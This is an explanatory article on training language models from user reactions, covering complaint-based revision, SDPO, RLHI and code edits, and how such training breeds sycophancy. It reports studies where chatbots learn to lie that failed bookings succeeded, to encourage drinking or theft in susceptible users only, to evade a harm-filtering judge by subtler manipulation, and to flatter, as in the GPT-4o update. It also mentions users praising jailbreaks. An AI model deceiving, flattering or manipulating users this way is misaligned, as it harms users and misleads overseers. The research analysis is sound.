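Before training on the feedback, Liu and colleagues checked what users praised. From each collection, they sampled 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random. In both collections, the requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than the others on an automatic measure of toxicity. The researchers read some of these requests and found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to keep going.

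A developer who rewarded praise would therefore reward some of these answers. The classifier would have classified the praise correctly, so lowering its flip rate wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues focused on complaints instead.

### Training on revised answers

The researchers compared two ways of replacing answers that users had complained about. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered the original request from scratch. In the other, it also saw the old answer and the complaint, and wrote a revised answer. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce the new answers from the request alone. They also tried KTO, which uses only whether feedback was positive or negative to make the original answers more or less likely.

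GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn questions written by people for the purpose, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores after training on 20,000 WildChat conversations:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
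| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement over the original models comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model. The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of using the complaint. It raised both models' MT-Bench scores but lowered their WildBench scores, Mistral's by 20 points. With LMSYS data, both WildBench scores also fell, and only Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose.

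Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows such instructions less closely. This is plausible because the model learns to produce the revised answer from the first message, even though that answer includes things the user asked for only afterwards. Some of these, such as a labelled y-axis, are reasonable to add unprompted, but others, such as answering as a pirate, are not.

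### Whether the judges are at fault

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints do help a model fix its answers, but that evaluations miss the improvement because the language models used as judges don't detect it.

To get answers with known faults, they first took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert one error into each, in four different ways: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, naming the wrong thing, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The model also wrote a complaint of the kind a hurried user might type. For real data, they took 1,000 complaints from public conversations, keeping only those that would apply to anyone with the same question. If a user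 asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that complaint would be excluded, because someone else asking for a pasta recipe may want meat.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the complaint and checked whether each revision addressed it.

| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
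|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the complaint revealed, which comes close to measuring the information lost when a complaint is reduced to a single number. On a sample of the inserted errors, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised the share it fixed by about 10 percentage points. Telling it what the problem was raised the share by about 17 points, and telling it how to fix the problem raised it by about 32.

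The researchers then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the two revisions side by side, without the complaint, and asked which was better. The decisive cases are those where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the fault. On real data, the judge picked that revision in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of 274 cases for Qwen3-8B. On inserted errors, the shares were higher, at 55% and 81% respectively.

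The result for inserted errors is more convincing. The judge could detect these errors when nothing else had changed, preferring the original answer to a copy that differed only in the error at least 96% of the time. It made mistakes when it also had to weigh differences in style and formatting, which made up more of the changes in revisions written without the complaint. Judges also did worse on errors that a model couldn't fix unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on errors Qwen3-8B could fix without help and 72% of the time on errors Qwen3-8B could fix only with the complaint.

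The evidence from real complaints is weaker. When a person checked a sample of the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, so some of the "decisive" real cases were probably not decisive. The automatic check was also given the complaint, while the side-by-side judge was not. If a user wanted something they hadn't asked for, the judge lacked that information, and preferring the other revision wasn't necessarily a mistake.

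The judges' lack of access to the complaints doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results either. A language model also scored MT-Bench, where the complaints helped. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare fresh answers with revised ones. Even when its input included the complaint, the revised answer won only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, compared with 19% and 9% without the complaint. Their reward model was much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may partly explain the low win rates.

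Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied revising answers and did not train a model. They expect their findings to hold for training too, but a trained model has to answer new users before they have complained, without the known complaint that guides a revision for a single user.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues train on the content of replies without writing any new answers. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model often knows what it should have written once it has the user's reply. It works as follows:

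1. The model answers a request, and the software records the probability it gave to each token of the answer.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The software adds that message to the original request, labelled as a future message to use as guidance. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in the answer it has already written.
4. The change in each token's log-probability becomes that token's advantage in a policy-gradient update.

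Write x for the conversation up to the request, o for the user's reply, y_i for the i-th token of the answer and y_<i for the tokens before it. The advantage is

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

and the update moves the parameters in the direction of the sum of A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i). This is REINFORCE with a separate reward for each token. Training treats A_i as a fixed number, just as it would a reward from outside.

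In the water example, the model's answer begins with "YES" and a comma. Suppose that it originally gave "YES" a probability of 60%, and that after "YES" it gave the comma 80% and stopping there 20%. With "I said YES or NO only" added to the request, suppose that "YES" rises to 90% and the comma falls to 5%. The advantage of "YES" is log(0.9/0.6) = +0.41, and the advantage of the comma is log(0.05/0.8) = −2.77. If training adjusted the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, and there were two options at each position, the probabilities would change like this:

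| Token | Before | In hindsight | Advantage | After an SDPO update | After a reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 60% | 90% | +0.41 | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| The comma | 80% | 5% | −2.77 | 78.2% | 79.4% |

The single reward lowers the probability of both tokens, and lowers the correct one's more because it had more room to change. SDPO raises the correct token's probability and applies most of the penalty to the comma, where the answer should have stopped. The update shrinks as the model's probabilities without the reply approach its probabilities with the reply, and is zero once they match. The model learns to answer as it would have if it had been given the reply in advance. This is called "self-distillation" because distillation trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities, and here both are the same model, with and without the reply.

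No classifier has to label the reply as positive or negative, so there is no separate flip rate to measure. But the model can still misinterpret the reply, and if it does, the hindsight probabilities are no better than the original ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that SDPO implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. I find this argument less persuasive than the method. Under their assumptions, the average advantage of an answer is the user's reward minus a second term, which also depends on the answer and so doesn't drop out as a baseline would. If one answer were worth more to the user than another regardless of what the user wrote next, both terms would be higher by the same amount for the better answer, and the advantage wouldn't reflect the difference. They describe their assumptions as idealised, and the case for SDPO rests on the experiments.

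### What self-distillation achieved

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for conversations that contain feedback. About 14,000 conversations had at least one follow-up message and yielded about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models in training, so the data was off-policy. The researchers couldn't correct for that because they didn't have the GPT models' token probabilities.

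They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, the two halves of Arena-Hard, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
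| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues think weaker models are less able to use the reply. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved by less than 2 points on every measure. Most of these gains are small, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

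When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the GPT answers in the same data, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains didn't come from copying GPT.

The third row of the table shows the results without selection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, in which many replies have nothing to do with the previous answer. The gains mostly shrank or disappeared, and maths and coding got slightly worse, but no score collapsed. This may be because unrelated replies usually produced advantages close to zero. For example, when a user who had asked for an email to a teammate next asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email, because the new question had no bearing on how it should be written. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages.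 Unrelated replies did occasionally produce weakly positive advantages, as if the user had mildly approved of the answer.

If the user doesn't reply, SDPO makes no update. The researchers dropped about 6,000 WildFeedback conversations because they ended after the first answer. These replies are missing selectively, with all the problems that causes, and an answer good enough to end the conversation gets no credit.

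The researchers also tested SDPO on simulated users with particular preferences, such as short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's style to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new one. The researchers note that the same adaptability would let a user steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since SDPO doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from manipulative ones.

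### When one user's preference becomes everyone's default

SDPO did less well in a later comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, used it to train two models on simulated feedback and averaged five runs. Qwen3-8B's overall score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, while Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. They were testing SDPO as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from it, but their explanation is worth taking seriously.

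They point out that one reply can contain several things that a model should learn in different ways. Suppose a user writes that the answer got a date wrong, asks for a kitchen analogy, and then requests a poem. Every correct answer needs the right date. The analogy suits this user but would be odd as a default, and the poem is a new request. In the real conversations they analysed, only about a fifth of the pieces in users' replies were necessary fixes, and more than two-fifths were optional preferences. SDPO trains on the whole reply without separating these pieces.

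The alternative, SLIFT, first has the model split each reply into pieces. One small add-on to the model learns the fixes, using a version of SDPO. A second add-on learns the preferences and decides whether any of them apply to each new answer. With SLIFT, the two models scored 55.9 and 53.2. When the first add-on also learned the preferences, Ministral3-14B's score dropped from 53.2 to 51.1, so learning fixes and preferences separately accounts for some of the gain.

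Li and colleagues also used a language model to judge the first piece of feedback on each task. It rated the feedback relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of those with real users. Methods that learn from the content of replies therefore probably look better in simulation than they would in use.

### Rewrites, hints and finished code

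Jin and colleagues' method, RLHI, is close to Liu and colleagues' revised answers, but it also trains the model against the answer that drew the complaint. The model rewrites that answer using the user's follow-up, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. A judge given information from each user's earlier conversations preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the rewrites used in training were made without the follow-up. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge has no information about the user, the scores were nearly equal, at 35.2% with the follow-up and 34.7% without it. That fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view that judges undervalue feedback they can't see. Without a filter to remove poor rewrites and low-quality data, most of RLHI's improvement over the original model disappeared.

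OpenClaw-RL, by Wang and colleagues, uses both whether a reply is positive and what it says. A judge model scores each reply +1, 0 or −1, and if the reply contains a usable correction, it also writes a short hint. The score applies to the whole answer, while the hint produces a separate advantage for each token, much as in SDPO. In a simulation, three users with simple preferences, such as no bold text, trained a shared assistant. With scores and hints combined, the assistant took 10.3 sessions on average to learn what they wanted, compared with 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. Hints contain more information, but many replies don't include a correction to base one on. When each user trained a separate assistant, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as software that just kept notes on the user (15.1), so it isn't clear that training is worth the effort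 for one person's simple preferences.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses edits instead of messages. It trains Tencent's code-completion model on the code that a programmer finally leaves where the model made its suggestion. This is supervised learning rather than a policy gradient, because the programmer supplies the right answer and the model's suggestion doesn't need a score. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.6% with Echo and 25.0% with the earlier model. The paper doesn't describe how users were assigned to the two models, so some of the difference may have other causes.

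Finished code is about as informative as a reaction can be, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick workaround the programmer meant to fix later. It is also limited to what the programmer knew, and Kongsilp notes the same limit for users' reactions in general.

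## When a pleased user is not a well-served one

Even a user who explains exactly what was wrong with an answer can only mention the faults they know about. Software can therefore classify a reaction correctly and match it to the right action, and training on it can still make the assistant worse. Here are four ways this could happen with the scheduling assistant:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The user can't see what the assistant did | It cancels the meeting, reports that it has moved it, and the user says thanks |
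| The benefit or harm comes later | It uses up the user's last free hour on Thursday, and the user finds out on the day that there is no time to prepare |
| The user likes agreement | The user asks if it was fair to skip the last meeting, and it says yes |
| The assistant changes the user's mood or choices | It can't find a free slot, so it persuades the user that the meeting isn't needed |

What a developer can do about misleading approval depends on its cause. A user who can't see a fault would usually object if someone pointed it out, but a user who likes agreement may know that the assistant is flattering them and still give it a thumbs-up. If the assistant has talked someone out of what they wanted, asking them again later doesn't help much, because the conversation has changed their opinion. In all four cases the error depends on the response, so collecting more reactions doesn't remove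 it.

Proofreading is an everyday example of an action that users can't fully see. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. Someone who accepts the corrected text without comparing it with the original would look like a satisfied user. People do notice some of the changes. In the paper's user study, heavy users more often said that the writing wasn't in their voice.

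### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from users who are pleased for the wrong reasons. They simulated the users with language models, partly because running such an experiment on real people could be unethical.

In each round, the chatbot held conversations starting from new situations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The software treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It left the other seven-eighths out of training, which resembles real use, where most users leave no rating. The researchers then updated the chatbot with KTO and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

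They did this in four settings, with 128,000 starting situations in total:

| Setting | Starting situations | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | 12,800 | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
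| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | Having gone ahead with it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that had mostly behaved well in these settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the method, which fine-tuned the chatbot only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the harmful behaviour to the feedback rather than the training algorithm.

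In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, which worked because they couldn't see the error message. Sometimes it continued as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. It also learned to change what users wanted by questioning their plans, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in such weather.

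The chatbot changed users' choices more clearly in the advice setting. These users hadn't decided whether to do something risky, such as trying a cigarette. The simulation gave those who did it a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for what users did after its advice, and it learned to make them much more likely to take the risk.

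### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask for help with a drinking problem probably don't want a chatbot to encourage them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and only the first group rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while behaving properly with everyone else. The result didn't depend on the word "gullible", since the chatbot could also learn from other differences between the groups.

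The policy-gradient update shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98% of users give +1 for discouraging a habit and −1 for encouraging it, and the other 2% do the opposite. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement has an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and the model learns to discourage everyone. If it can, the 2% are in effect a separate prompt on which encouragement earns +1. The model learns to encourage them more slowly because they supply only one reaction in 50, but the other users' reactions don't stop it.

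Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A long conversation or stored memories may give a chatbot a lot of information about its user.

### Why added safety data and a judge fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into each round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. Yet the added data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

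The tests were poor at detecting the harm even without the added data. The scores often hardly changed when all users rewarded bad behaviour, and when 2% of therapy users rewarded it, they were no different from the original model's. One would expect this if the chatbot misbehaves only when a conversation contains signs of a susceptible user, since general test questions don't contain such signs.

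The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale where the model removed anything above 2. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Presumably the slightly more encouraging replies still got better ratings, and training kept reinforcing that tendency until the replies were ones the judge would have flagged. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the harm. Filtering stopped the chatbot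 from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

### What the simulation can't establish

The experiments don't show how common this kind of feedback is, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to have particular tastes. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for risky choices to lead to better ratings. The error message in the booking setting also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which probably ruled out some honest ways for the chatbot to please the user, such as offering to try again.

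The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit such feedback, even when it comes from a small minority of users and even when the model has had safety training. The basic problem is also plausible outside these simulations. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which training on annotators' judgements led models to mislead the annotators about whether answers were correct. Even users who aren't gullible can miss an error that is never displayed.

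They expected more harm when training optimizes over a longer horizon, because a chatbot would have more time to influence the user. But when they extended conversations to as many as 10 steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

### Which replies made a chatbot better

In an earlier experiment, described in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public, along with the users' replies. They trained classifiers to predict features of the user's next reply, such as whether it would be long or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate responses to each message, and the software chose the one with the highest predicted score.

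Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's. In the table, preference is the percentage of comparisons that the new version won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns are based on a language model's judgments, which matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted | Preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
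| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| A positive or neutral reply of at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

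The improvements for long replies and joyful replies were statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing responses that would keep the conversation going didn't improve the chatbot, and it led to the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke users into replying once more. If so, the chatbot would be changing the user's mood to get a better score, although nobody instructed it to provoke anyone.

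The rise in controversial messages may partly be chance. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 responses per version. If so, the standard error is about 4 points for the 7.5-point rise and about 3.3 points for the 8.5-point fall for joyful replies. A chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss, so the fall isn't entirely an improvement.

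Continued conversation is also a strange measure of satisfaction because users leave when they have what they came for. It penalises the last message of every conversation, whereas rewarding hearts led Meta's later chatbot to say "bye" too often. Long replies from users are similarly ambiguous, since a user may write 20 words out of interest or anger. The version that favoured such replies was both the most preferred and one of the two most unfriendly.

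This experiment tested fairly weak optimisation, because the software could only choose among responses that BlenderBot already produced, and the researchers didn't release the new versions and retrain on the results. A policy-gradient method could move much further from the original chatbot.

### How people rate assistants that agree with them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both how much people like a chatbot's agreement and how it affects them. In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily endorsed their actions or did not. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing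 to make amends.

In the other experiment, 804 people read about conflicts in which most outside readers had blamed the narrator, and then rated the situation from the narrator's point of view. The chatbot's agreement again raised the quality rating by 9%, and it reduced willingness to make amends by 28%. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they couldn't tell how many apologies the chatbot prevented. But training on these quality ratings would make the chatbot more agreeable.

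Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more flattery keeps raising ratings. They compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with three versions instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree almost regardless of the facts. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-focused version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the supportive version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

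Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-focused version lowest, giving it an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The flattering versions did no better than the default. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on their emails, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

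These ratings give a developer reason not to make the default more candid, but little reason to make it more flattering, perhaps because it already agrees with people a great deal. However, the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small preference for flattery that would still be enough to influence training on millions of reactions.

The policy questions had no correct answers, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful assistant might keep the accuracy without losing people's approval.

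### Better essays from an assistant that people liked less

Users can also underrate an assistant that benefits them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research had 297 people write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that asked them to plan before it would write a draft. It showed one panel about the brief's reader and purpose, then another for dividing the work into parts. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary assistant.

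| | First brief | Second brief, ordinary assistant for all |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in essay quality | 0.29 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Average time, planning group | 27.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Average time, others | 16.4 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled the topic three days later, planning group | 64.6% | 54.4% |
| Recalled the topic three days later, others | 45.6% | 38.0% |

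After the first brief, the planning group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding. A developer who trained on those ratings would remove the planning panels.

Someone in a hurry could reasonably have given the AI a low rating. An advantage of 0.29 standard deviations means that a random essay from the planning group would beat a random essay from the others about 58% of the time, and it took people 11 extra minutes. The second brief is better evidence that the ratings missed a benefit. The planning group wrote better essays in about the same time, apparently because they had learned to give the AI clearer instructions, and they had rated the AI's helpfulness before they could see this improvement.

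The evidence for the later benefit is modest. The p-value for the second brief was 0.037, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. A language model scored the essays, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's, although human raters who read 107 of the essays found a larger advantage. Only 159 people returned for the memory test, which asked only about the topics. Kewenig and colleagues collected explicit ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how spontaneous reactions would have differed.

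### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

The best-known case of this problem in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By two days later, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, then withdrew the update over about a day.

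Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says the thumbs reward is often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

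OpenAI's test results had looked good partly because none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time but hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to let volunteers try some updates early.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI gave a slightly different explanation, that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That suggests users' taste for agreement was only part of the problem and some of the harm came with repeated use, since an answer that feels supportive once may be bad for someone who hears it every day. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that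 reward caused.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's remark about thumbs-down suggests the milder option of training on complaints and ignoring praise. That would remove the direct reward for flattery. But complaints can mislead too, as when the simulated users punished the chatbot for admitting that a booking had failed.

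### What users notice that others miss

Developers still have good reason to listen to users, who know what they wanted and often find out whether they got it, while an annotator sees only the text. In the previous section's experiments, real complaints pointed to faults that a strong judge model often missed. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the sycophancy its tests had missed.

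The A/B test before that release had also relied on users, who had seemed to like the model. Reactions may therefore be more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A developer who reads 50 angry messages about the same fault can investigate it, even if the average rating has gone up.

Some reactions, such as a user keeping a code edit, are harder for a model to get by misleading the user, because faulty code still doesn't work when it comes with a friendly message.

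### Waiting for the outcome

If users praise an answer too early, a developer could delay the reward, for example by rewarding the booking assistant only after the guest has checked in at the hotel. When the problem is a hidden action, the developer may not need to wait that long, because software can check immediately whether the reservation exists.

A later reaction isn't the same as a later outcome, though. A user may be just as pleased a month after the assistant convinced them that they were right in an argument. If the assistant talks a user out of a trip, there is no reservation to check, so the developer has to count abandoned requests as well as completed ones.

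Later outcomes also depend on many things besides one answer. For a benefit the size of the one in the second brief (0.21 standard deviations), a developer would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Delayed outcomes are therefore more practical for comparing two versions of an assistant than for rewarding individual replies. The comparison should assign users at random, because people who choose to use planning panels may write better essays anyway.

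### Limiting the weight of reactions

A developer can also combine users' approval with another reward and keep its weight low. Suppose a careful grader gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' average approval is 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the total reward is the grader's score plus w times the approval, the honest answer leads by

(0.8 − 0.6) + w × (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.5 × w.

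Training then favours honesty as long as w is below 0.4. But if the grader can't tell the two answers apart and gives both 0.7, training favours flattery at any weight above zero. With REINFORCE, a low weight at least slows this down. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the grader's scores are tied, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

Reactions can also have more influence than their weight in the formula suggests. If approval varies five times as much between answers as the grader's score does, a weight of 0.2 on approval gives the two equal influence. A limit on the weight is easy to add and worth having, but it protects users only against faults that lower the grader's score.

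### Separate rewards for safety and accuracy

Those other rewards need information that the user's reaction doesn't contain. For the booking assistant, this could be the reservation system's records. A grader that reads only the conversation may fail to detect the same false claim that the user believed. It can also give a higher score because the user is pleased, as the conversation rater in Zhang and colleagues' study of validation-seeking users probably did.

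Accuracy rewards also have to cover situations where flattery occurs. Naveed and Fain's four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a standard knowledge test, where no user expressed an opinion, but ranged from 8.7% to 81.9% when a user argued with them. A developer who rewarded accuracy only on plain questions would see almost no difference between the most candid version and the most flattering one.

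The safety data in Williams and colleagues' experiments probably failed for a similar reason. It came from other conversations and didn't counteract the behavior that susceptible users were rewarding. A safety reward should work better if it scores the same conversations that users react to. But the researchers' judge was applied to those conversations, and the kinds of manipulation it missed survived. Developers therefore need to keep checking how the assistant gets the judge's approval.

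### Audits by user group

Harm to a small group can be hard to see in an average. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with 2% of its users and behaves well with everyone else. Only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, so an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 16% chance of finding no harmful ones, but would find about 90 by reading 100 from that group.

Knowing which group to check is difficult because the assistant could respond to any cue that predicts how someone will react, not just obvious ones such as age or language. Auditors could instead start with the conversations that users rated highest, since those have the most influence on training, and harm that is rare overall could be common among them. Williams and colleagues' method uses only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If it ranks all users together and the susceptible 2%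 give the highest ratings, those users' conversations make up 32% of the positive examples.

Such audits put users' privacy at risk. The highest-rated conversations may include very personal ones, and sorting people by how easily they are influenced creates sensitive information about them. Audits only detect the problem, so the developer still has to change the reward and check the same users again.
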